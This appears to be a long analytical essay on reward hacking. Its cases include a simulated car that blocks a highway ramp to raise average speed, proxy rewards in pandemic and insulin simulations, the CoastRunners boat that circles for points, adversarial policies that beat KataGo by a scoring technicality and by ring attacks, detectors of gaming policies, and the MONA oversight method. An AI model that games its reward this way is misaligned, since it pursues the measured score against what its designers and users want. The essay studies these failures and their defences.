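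Still, average speed is the wrong concept only for someone who wants short commutes. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used the same simulator to test ways of writing rewards, with average speed as one of two "ground-truth" goals for traffic. They needed a known goal to see whether a method could recover it, and weren't recommending average speed as a traffic policy. By that standard, a policy that raised average speed by blocking the ramp would succeed.

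The results also suggest why people choose average speed as the goal. A language model given a detailed description of that goal wrote a reward that ranked test runs in exactly the intended order, a correlation of 1.00. Given an equally detailed description of the other goal, which balanced speed against safe distances and smooth driving, the model wrote a reward whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the intended one.

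### Almost every proxy is hackable

A formal definition might do better than these labels. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Average speed is hackable by this definition, because switching from merging to blocking the ramp is such a change.

Hardly any proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the optimizer can choose any policy, including partly random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the rewards gives every policy the same score. Limiting the choice to policies close to the best doesn't remove this requirement.

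A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it gets into each situation, and an optimizer can adjust those frequencies in small steps. If two rewards weight the situations even slightly differently, some small adjustment will raise one and lower the other.

Unhackable rewards are easier to find when there is only a finite list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, for an owner who values each room equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks one clean room above two. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

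A traffic controller with finely adjustable settings is closer to the first situation, so a disagreement about values alone can make two people's rewards hackable proxies for each other. Suppose two people accept the same traffic measurements, but one counts an hour on the ramp the same as an hour on the mainline, and the other counts it as an hour and a quarter because waiting at a signal is more annoying. In an average Minnesota corridor during one peak period, metering saved 590 hours on the mainline and added 516 on the ramps. Considering only travel time, the first person sees a gain of 74 hours, and the second sees a loss of 55 (590 − 1.25 × 516 = −55). Metering therefore raises the first person's reward and lowers the second's.

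If two people multiply ramp time by w₁ and w₂, they will disagree about any change whose ratio of mainline hours saved to ramp hours lost is between w₁ and w₂. Bringing the weights closer together narrows that range but doesn't eliminate it. The definition therefore can't be used to tell an ordinary difference of values from a faulty reward.

Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It also counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if no optimizer would ever find that policy. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The smaller networks optimized a hackable reward and their car still merged, so a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking.

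### Doing worse than ordinary driving

*Correlated Proxies* takes a less strict approach, based on how people choose a proxy. Designers who pick average speed picture ordinary traffic, where higher speeds usually mean shorter trips, and don't check the proxy against every conceivable policy. In a talk about the paper, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explains that the base policy may represent the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. In the traffic case, the base policy is a network trained to imitate the standard model of human driving.

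The definition has two parts. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive under the base policy:

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true], with r > 0.

At each moment of ordinary driving, the proxy and the true reward are each some number of standard deviations (σ) above or below their averages. The correlation r is the average product of these two numbers over all moments. It is positive if speed tends to be above average when the commute reward is too. Requiring a positive r excludes proxies that never made sense. Someone who optimizes the opposite of what they want has made a mistake, but it would be odd to call the result reward hacking.

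Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimized for the proxy, does worse than the base policy:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_base).

In the traffic results below, the true reward is negative commute time, so numbers closer to zero are better. Each figure for the trained policies is the median of five training runs.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, imitating human drivers | −2.28 |
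| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Optimizing speed alone made the result about 25 times worse than human-like driving, so blocking the ramp is clearly reward hacking under this definition. A mediocre policy that did at least as well as the base policy would not count.

That improves on treating every difference in weights as hackability, but to apply the definition, someone still has to supply the true reward. On travel time alone, the person who weights each ramp hour at 1.25 would find that Minnesota's meters did worse than unmetered traffic, and the other person would find that they did better. People can also dispute the base policy. A four-minute wait is a relief compared with the 20-minute waits of the late 1990s, but a new burden compared with the ramps before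 metering.

### Why the two papers found opposite correlations

*Correlated Proxies* found that higher speeds were associated with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the same two rewards in the same merging task, the only negative correlation among the four cases they checked. The two findings can both be right because the studies measured different things.

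*Correlated Proxies* compared individual moments of human-like driving. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs driven by networks being trained to maximize speed, with 30 runs for each network. They took one version of each network from the first 1 percent of training and another from when its proxy reward was highest.

A blocked ramp could reverse the sign of the correlation between higher highway speed and lower delay. Suppose that in one run all the cars merge and highway speeds vary between 18 and 22 metres per second. In another run, a car sits on the ramp throughout and highway speeds vary between 23 and 27. Within each run, delay is lower when highway speed is higher. But the second run is faster overall, and its average commute is longer because of the stuck car. Human drivers almost never block the ramp for a whole run, so the correlation is positive under human driving.

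If the researchers had used a partly trained network as the base policy and compared whole runs, average speed would not have qualified as a proxy, and the blocked ramp would simply have resulted from choosing a bad goal. The blocking counts as reward hacking because they took human driving as normal. That choice is sensible for a road but may be much harder to make for a task that no human has done before.

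### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, and *Correlated Proxies* uses this fact to prevent the hack. The policy still earns its reward for speed, but it pays a penalty for spending its time differently from the base policy. Training maximizes

J_proxy(π) − λ × √χ²(μ_π, μ_base), where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²).

Here μ_π is the share of time that policy π spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting less. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far those shares are from the base policy's. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty, which can be weaker when the proxy correlates closely with the true reward.

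Suppose human drivers spend 1 percent of their time standing still on the ramp, and the only two states we count are standing still and moving. For a policy that stands still 2 percent of the time, √χ² is about 0.1. For one that stands still half the time, it is about 4.9, so the penalty is roughly fifty times larger. If a policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite.

An obvious objection to the penalty is that it applies to any unfamiliar behaviour, whether a trick or a good idea, and people use optimizers partly to find things that nobody does already. *Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that in the extreme case, where the only way to improve both rewards involves a situation that the base policy never encounters, the method can't give credit for the improvement. Ramp metering could have been such a case. To drivers who had only used open ramps, a line of cars stopping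 at a signal and entering one at a time would have been almost as unfamiliar as a blocked ramp.

Stricter protection is likely to make this problem worse. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the original method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. But the correlation describes only what happens under the base policy, so it doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be in states the base policy never visits. Training for the worst case therefore pushes the new policy to avoid those states.

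Unfamiliar behavior isn't a reliable sign of gaming either. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted network. They reported results from three detectors for the networks trained on average speed. Given one bad policy and one acceptable one, the best detector would pick out the bad one 71 percent of the time, and the other two would do so 53 and 55 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

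The traffic results partly answer the objection. The penalized policy cut human drivers' commute cost roughly in half, from 2.28 to 1.15, and achieved 84 percent of the improvement that came from training directly on the true reward. So a policy can do much better than human drivers without behaving very differently from them, perhaps by choosing better moments to merge.

This reply is limited because the figure of −1.15 comes from the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer in practice would not have the true reward. With a quarter of that strength, the result was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. With half the strength, the median was −1.35, but the results varied so widely that at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Too strong a penalty was much safer. At five times the best strength, the policy scored −1.85, which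 still beat human-like driving.

Merging may also be an easy case, because good merging looks a lot like ordinary driving. In the same paper's pandemic simulation, the best penalized policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. This gap would make sense if the best policies there were unusual, although the flaw in the proxy could also explain part of it.

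### How a blocked ramp differs from a meter

A ramp meter with a long enough red light would also block the ramp, so we can't settle much from the difference between reduced flow and zero flow alone. How the burden of waiting grows over time matters more.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five cars a minute arrive at a ramp, and that holding them all back saves highway drivers a combined 30 minutes for every minute it lasts. After T minutes, the highway drivers have saved 30T minutes, and the 5T cars in the queue have waited an average of T/2 minutes each, or 2.5T² minutes in total. The total wait exceeds the saving after 12 minutes. For someone who counts a minute on the ramp as half a minute, that happens after 24 minutes, and for someone who counts it as a tenth, after two hours. If the ramp drivers' time counts at all, a block that never ends will eventually lose more time than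 it saves.

That is a good reason to treat the blocked ramp as a hack without first agreeing on how to weigh people's time. A meter with a maximum wait is different because the time lost and the time saved both grow in proportion to how long the metering lasts. If five cars arrive each minute and each waits the full four minutes that Minnesota later allowed, drivers lose a total of 20 minutes for every minute of metering. Whether the losses outweigh the savings can then depend on how much a minute on the ramp counts, so people who accept all the measurements can still disagree.

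By this measure, a signal that released one car an hour would belong in the same category as the blocked ramp. With 300 cars arriving every hour, the queue would grow by 299 cars an hour instead of 300.

Planned ramp closures are a harder case. Highway agencies sometimes close an on-ramp completely, for repairs or to protect the mainline at rush hour. No cars enter from the ramp, and anyone who stayed at the barrier would wait until the closure ended. Yet few people would call this gaming, even if it annoyed them.

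The main reason is that drivers can go another way. If the detour adds four minutes to each trip, diverted drivers lose a total of 20 minutes for every minute the closure in the example lasts, while the others save 30. If the detour adds eight minutes, diverted drivers lose 40, and the closure isn't worthwhile unless they count for less than the others. Either way, the time lost no longer grows faster than the time saved. The merits of a closure, like those of a meter, therefore depend partly on the length of the detour, which engineers can measure, and partly on how much the diverted drivers should count. The cars on the simulated ramp had no detour. With a second ramp nearby and a sign directing drivers to it, the same stationary car might have shortened the average commute.

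The remaining difference is who chose the trade-off. An agency decides on a closure, as it does with a meter, which answers the complaint about authority. This is a difference in kind, but it doesn't help the people who are stuck. If an agency closed the only road out of a village to keep a highway moving, the villagers would be as badly off as the drivers behind the simulated car, even if the agency had made the decision properly.

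## Pandemic and insulin simulations in which the goal itself is disputed

Pan and colleagues ran two other simulations, one in which a network set restrictions during a pandemic and one in which it gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Larger networks again scored worse on the true reward, but many people would prefer what they did, whereas few would defend a car that blocks a ramp forever.

### Restrictions before the hospitals filled up

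The pandemic simulator models the spread of Covid-19 through a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the network receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, loosens or keeps the restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward combines public health with the health of the economy, which strict restrictions harm. The true reward also includes a political cost.

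Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner than smaller ones. They kept both the average use of intensive-care beds and the average level of restrictions low, presumably because a small outbreak takes less time to control. Pan and colleagues still counted this as misaligned because the larger networks tightened the rules while hospitals were still quiet, and restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest.

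The researchers describe this unrest only as a possibility, and their paper and its appendices contain no formula for the political cost. Readers therefore can't work out how much unrest would cancel out a given improvement in health.

A political cost could also mean two things. If people who see no danger ignore the rules, early restrictions will fail to stop the disease. That is a factual objection, and researchers could test it with a better model of compliance. But if people obey the rules and resent the government, someone has to decide how much resentment matters compared with deaths, and whether a government's popularity should count at all.

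When the researchers increased the rate of random testing, which gave the network a clearer view of infections, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Early knowledge may be less useful under a reward that penalizes acting before the public can see the danger, even though most people would expect better testing to improve a pandemic response.

### The dispute over England's first lockdown

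The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, modelling shows that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The chair's statement on the full report gives this as a 48 percent reduction, which implies that about 48,000 people died in that period.

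The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found that if restrictions had come sooner, while cases were still few, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. In the simulation, the larger networks similarly reduced both illness and restrictions by acting early. A reward that penalizes restrictions imposed before hospitals fill up would favour the kind of delay that the Inquiry criticized.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, dispute part of the evidence. They argue that infections in England were probably falling before 23 March. To estimate when people caught the disease, they worked backwards from the dates of deaths, using the relation

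expected deaths on day t = sum over all delays d of f(t − d) × p(d).

Here f(t − d) is the number of people infected d days earlier who would eventually die, and p(d) is the probability that such a person dies d days after infection. Death typically comes a little over three weeks after infection. The researchers looked for a smooth curve f that would produce the daily deaths hospitals recorded, and the curve they found peaked before the lockdown. In a separate survey, a random sample of people with antibodies reported when their symptoms had started, and their answers put the peak slightly earlier still.

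*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the figure of 23,000 came from modelling by a team at Imperial College London. Imperial's studies of the first wave had found that infections were surging until the eve of lockdown. One of the models behind these studies allowed the rate of spread to change only when government policy changed. Wood and colleagues rebuilt it, and when they let the rate vary smoothly instead, infections peaked before the lockdown. In the *Spectator*, Wood calls Imperial's claim of surging infections and about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable".

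Such estimates depend heavily on when infections peak. If infections double every week until a lockdown reverses them, locking down a week earlier halves the wave. If infections are about to fall anyway, locking down earlier saves fewer lives.

However, if infections peaked before the lockdown, the likely reasons are the advisory restrictions and people's own caution, which would also have saved lives if they had come sooner. Wood and colleagues grant that their results are consistent with lockdowns having reduced infections further. Their evidence therefore counts more against the claim that a mandatory lockdown was necessary than against the claim that governments acted late. They also suggest that suppressing a first wave can postpone infections and make the second wave larger. The Inquiry's estimate stops at 1 July 2020, so it would not include deaths from a larger second wave.

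A critic in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 percent on average. This is weaker evidence about the Inquiry's claim, because early and late lockdowns could have had very different effects and still produced that average.

Better data could narrow these disagreements, but Wood and colleagues also object to the cost of the response. They suppose that the measures saved at most 300,000 lives in the UK and that each person saved had about ten years left to live, which gives a total of 3 million years. They put the cost at £1 trillion in extra borrowing and lost economic activity, or about £333,000 per year of life saved. The body that approves new medicines for the National Health Service usually applies a limit of about £30,000.

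Some of that trillion would have been lost under any response, as they acknowledge, and the figure covers the whole response, not just an earlier start. But even if the cost were half as large, it would still be more than five times the usual limit. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry starts from a different value, a government's "overarching duty to preserve life", and says no government could have tolerated the number of deaths its advisers expected. Someone could accept every number in the cost calculation and still agree with the chair.

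The simulated policy might please both sides, since it kept illness and restrictions low. The most likely objectors are people who reject restrictions before the danger is visible and people who doubt that early restrictions work so well outside a simulator. The second objection is reasonable, because if simulated people change their habits only when the rules change, the simulator will overstate the effect of the rules by including precautions that real people would have taken anyway.

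### Insulin for better health or lower cost

In the insulin simulation, a patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals and wears a glucose monitor. Every five minutes, the network receives the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose. Pan and colleagues used a measure of the patient's risk of acute hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, as the proxy reward. Their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. They chose it to represent a poorer patient, who may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest one.

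Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. This is a little surprising because insulin lowers blood sugar, so perhaps they also timed the doses better. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost more overall than the smaller networks' treatment, so the researchers counted it as misaligned.

At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. If a safer treatment uses 20 extra units a day, it adds $6.40 to the daily cost and pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit about every seven months.

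This calculation treats an emergency purely as a bill. Let v be the amount, in dollars, that someone would pay to avoid the danger and distress of the episode itself. In simplified form, the extra insulin is then worthwhile if

(1,350 + v) × visits avoided > 0.32 × extra units of insulin.

Setting v to zero gives the poorer patient's goal. If v is $3,000, preventing one visit every 22 months is enough. As v grows, the calculation approaches one in which only health matters. A simulation can estimate the number of visits avoided but can't determine v.

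The poorer patient can also object on factual grounds. Pan and colleagues cite research on patients who use too little insulin because of its cost. If a patient can't afford a treatment and skips doses, the treatment that looks safest in a simulator may not be safest in practice. The paper itself is inconsistent about the goal. A summary table gives the objective as minimizing health risk, while the text makes cost the true reward.

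*Correlated Proxies* studies the same task with the goals swapped. Its true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and its proxy favours saving money on insulin.

| | Pan and colleagues | *Correlated Proxies* |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Low health risk | Low spending on insulin |
| True reward | Low cost of insulin and hospital visits | Low health risk |
| Effect of optimizing the proxy | Lower risk, more insulin, higher cost | Less insulin, glucose far outside the healthy range |
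| Verdict on extra insulin that lowers risk but raises total cost | Hacking | Improvement |

The last row describes a change in dosing that gives the patient more insulin, lowers their risk and raises their costs. If cost is the true reward, a network that makes this change has improved the proxy at the expense of the real goal, but if health is the true reward, the change is what the researchers want. Switching back to the cheaper treatment reverses both judgments. Each change has the same medical consequences for the patient whichever reward is treated as the true one.

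Pan and colleagues include hospital visits in the cost, while the proxy in *Correlated Proxies* concerns spending on insulin, so the two papers are not exact opposites. A patient who saves on insulin but ends up in hospital may not save money overall. Hardly anyone, rich or poor, would choose a treatment that leaves their glucose far outside the healthy range.

Yet the cost measure might miss this harm too. Pan and colleagues report only one hospital price, for an episode of low blood sugar, but too little insulin causes high blood sugar. If their measure counts no other emergencies, an optimizer could score well by giving the patient almost no insulin. Their true reward would then be a bad proxy for what even the poorer patient wants.

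### Results with and without a penalty

*Correlated Proxies* again compares each trained policy with a base policy. In the insulin simulation, the base policy imitates a standard dosing controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. In the pandemic simulation, it imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments used.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the two columns use different scales.

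| Policy | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| With a penalty for unfamiliar choices | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| With a penalty for unfamiliar combinations of situation and choice | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Saving on insulin made the health score about eight times worse than under the base policy. Penalizing unfamiliar doses prevented most of that damage, but the score was still no better than the base policy's. A slightly smaller dose is never very unusual, yet small reductions can add up and move the patient's glucose far from its normal range. A penalty that also accounts for glucose levels can prevent this, and it achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training directly on health.

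In the pandemic simulation, the same penalty achieved only 11 percent of the possible improvement, about half as much as the best version of the penalty.

The pandemic hacking result is also harder to interpret than the insulin one. The proxy leaves out only political cost, and the researchers tuned the training so that the network would optimize the proxy properly. If the network did improve on health and the economy, the entire fall from −12.26 to −29.57 came from political cost, and someone who gives that cost no weight would consider the policy better than the base policy.

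People could also dispute the base policy. Its standard for normal behaviour is based partly on what governments did, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four UK governments acted too late.

### A detection test without the ambiguous cases

The detectors that Pan and colleagues tried on the traffic policies compare a policy's choices with those of a trusted network. They belong to a benchmark that also covers the pandemic simulation. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with those of other policies, and the researchers then left out the ambiguous ones. This left 13 pandemic policies, six problematic and seven acceptable.

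Pairing each problematic pandemic policy with each acceptable one gives 42 pairs. The best of the three detectors identified the problematic policy in 37 of them (88 percent), and the other two did so in 25 and 19. Guessing would get about 21.

Leaving out ambiguous cases is a reasonable start. Doubtful labels would make the scores harder to interpret, and a detector that fails on clear cases is unlikely to do better on unclear ones. But the 88 percent figure therefore applies only to clear cases, and someone checking a new policy can't remove the unclear ones in advance.

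Leaving out ambiguous policies could have a large effect on the detector's score. Suppose Pan and colleagues had kept four of them and judged two problematic and two acceptable, which would have made 72 pairs. If the best detector did no better than chance on the 30 new pairs, it would get about 52 of the 72 right, and its score would fall from 88 to 72 percent. The real effect is unknown because they don't report how many policies they left out.

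The benchmark also used "ambiguous" narrowly, for a policy with a middling true reward rather than one whose goal people dispute. A policy of early restrictions could be firmly labeled "problematic" because of its political cost, even though many people would praise it. If someone thought political cost shouldn't count and so reversed every label, the best detector would be right about only five of the 42 pairs, though it would still be detecting the same differences from the trusted network. Whether those differences count as gaming depends on the true reward the researchers chose, because the labels are based on it.

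### Why an experiment needs a fixed goal

The researchers have a good defence, because studying flawed rewards requires some fixed true reward to compare the proxy with, and they can choose one without claiming that it is right. Pan and colleagues present treatment cost as the true reward from one "patient's perspective". In *Correlated Proxies*, the true reward stands for whatever the system's designer intends. Both papers study what happens when an optimizer pursues one goal and people want another, and any two goals that people might plausibly hold are enough for that.

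The reversal even supports their general point, because optimizing health made treatment more expensive and optimizing cost damaged health. A designer who optimizes only one of these goals can do harm if the other is the right one.

This defence works for the claim that optimizing one goal can damage another. It works less well for the broader claim that more capable agents tend to behave worse, because that depends on whether people should care about the damaged goal. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, five flawed rewards lowered the true reward, including one from the pandemic simulation and one from the insulin simulation. Someone who puts health before the cost of insulin and gives no weight to political cost would count only three, all from traffic simulations.

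Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring the same policies under several versions of the true reward and reporting where the conclusions differ. A treatment that leaves a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range would probably do badly under most of them. Early restrictions and extra insulin would do well under some and badly under others.

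## Surprising wins in Go and a boat race that never ends

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and compare at the end how much of the board each controls. Experts may dispute whether a program's strange move will help it win, but they agree that the goal is to win, whereas people can disagree about whether a diabetes treatment should be safer or cheaper.

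### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn early to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which by the usual reasoning gives the opponent too much safe territory along the edge.

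Dharna and colleagues collected Silver's memory of players suspecting an operator error, as well as an account from Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who watched from London. Lanctot recalled that Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to the room, was taken aback and paused, and that the group spent the next hour or two unsure what AlphaGo was planning. The stone became part of a pattern in the centre of the board, and Silver credits that pattern with winning the game.

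One win is weak evidence for a single move, because a stronger player can win despite a mistake. Later adoption by professionals is better evidence. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned entirely by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own sequences, which Silver says top players now study and use.

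Silver helped build both programs, but independent research also found a change in how people play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for each human move.

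Shin and colleagues found that Go professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and this novelty became associated with higher quality. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement when they compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from before and after the first public release of such a program.

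Both studies used a program to judge the moves, so a player who memorized a program's top-rated moves would score well. This problem is less serious because the programs are good enough at Go to beat the best professionals. The original dispute about Move 37 was factual, and these results settled it about as well as results can. In Google's *8 years later*, Lee recalls being amazed by AlphaGo's moves.

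Lee has a different complaint about what followed. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that towforce (2026) quotes on a chess forum, that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art. Better win rates don't address this complaint, because he isn't disputing that the moves win.

### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points that circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average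 20 percent more than human players.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. Anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people, but a minute of watching it would have shown that it didn't.

The rest of the game vindicated Move 37, but a longer run would not have vindicated the boat. It would only have earned more points, and nobody doubted that circling earned points. People objected because the points had stopped measuring what they wanted from a race, and no expert seems to have defended the boat as a good racer. A player who cared only about points might still copy it, and would have learned something useful from its circling in the lagoon.

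Krakovna and colleagues explain the failure as a problem with reward shaping, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal, as in the Lego task. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, this means that every position has a value, and the agent earns the change in value when it moves. If the value is the percentage of the course completed, a boat that goes from 40 to 45 percent earns 5 points but loses them if it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing. In the actual game, the boat earned points from the lagoon targets on every lap and never lost them.

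OpenAI also suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since almost all people would try to finish the race. That would probably have worked here. But imitation, like the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour in the traffic simulation, discourages whatever people don't already do, which before 2016 included playing shoulder hits on the fifth line in Go.

### Beating KataGo on a technicality

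A game's score can also be disputed when everyone wants to win but disagrees about what counts as a win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, when they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It usually combines the network with a search that tries out possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could also predict KataGo's replies by querying its network, so it learned what beats KataGo in particular.

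The adversary's early strategy was to secure one corner and scatter hopeless stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules used for computer Go, uncaptured stones stay on the board. KataGo therefore got no points for the territory around the adversary's stray stones, and the adversary won with the points from its one corner.

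The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary.

Many Go players did not consider this a real win. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on an online Go server's forum, one player wrote that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". All of that server's rulesets include removing dead stones, so the trick should fail there as long as the players agree which stones are dead.

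Some critics also believed that KataGo had trained under different rules from those used to score the games, or was playing with a setting that makes it pass early to please human opponents. Wang and colleagues reply that this setting was off and that KataGo lost under rules it was "both trained and configured to use". KataGo's usual training rules do excuse a player from capturing some dead stones, but only in territory whose surrounding stones could never be captured, even if their owner kept passing. KataGo's territory in these games was not that secure. One critic in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* withdrew the objection after checking this definition.

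Another participant accepted the facts about the rules but still didn't think KataGo had a problem, because a little search was usually enough to reveal that passing would lose, and people rarely run it without search. Training the network to avoid the trick might make it weaker elsewhere or more tedious to play against. One commenter regarded the early pass as a success, because KataGo had learned to play as its human users would want.

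By that stage, the dispute was mainly about what KataGo is for. Wang and colleagues were looking for a weakness in its network and had good evidence of one. The players could accept that evidence and still say the adversary had not beaten KataGo at the game they play. It is hard to call either side mistaken, since a program can be a good practice partner and still lose under its own rules.

### Beating KataGo at ordinary Go

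Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was safe. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the change also forced KataGo to move in some standoffs where whoever moves loses stones.

A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness that did not depend on scoring. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

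| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the new adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the passing repair. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72 percent win rate comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, but even about 59 percent would be remarkable for an opponent that loses to amateurs.

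One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. People have since used the method against several other leading programs. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such rings rarely occur in human games, which may be why nobody had noticed the weakness.

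A LessWrong commenter wrote that the new attack answered the complaint about technicalities. I agree, because people win at Go by capturing stones, and they also prepare for an opponent's weaknesses. The win is misleading only if someone treats results against KataGo as a proxy for skill. By that measure the adversary would rank above every professional, even though a competent amateur can beat it.

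### Repairs that did not last

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After more training against networks trained this way, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

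Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. The table shows how often a ring attack beat each defended program when the program used 65,536 visits per move.

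| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against any fixed attack, but new attacks kept working, usually with another variation on the ring. Human players can easily handle all of these variations. The researchers suspect that self-play training is part of the cause, since it gives a program little incentive to explore positions that it never creates itself.

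### Allowing only moves that an overseer understands

In each round of repair, someone had to find a bad strategy before KataGo could train against it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent some bad strategies that nobody has recognized. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits an agent to plans whose steps make sense to an overseer, the person or program that judges its actions.

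Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

An action that earns nothing by itself can therefore become a habit if it leads to a large reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make it without seeing what the action leads to.

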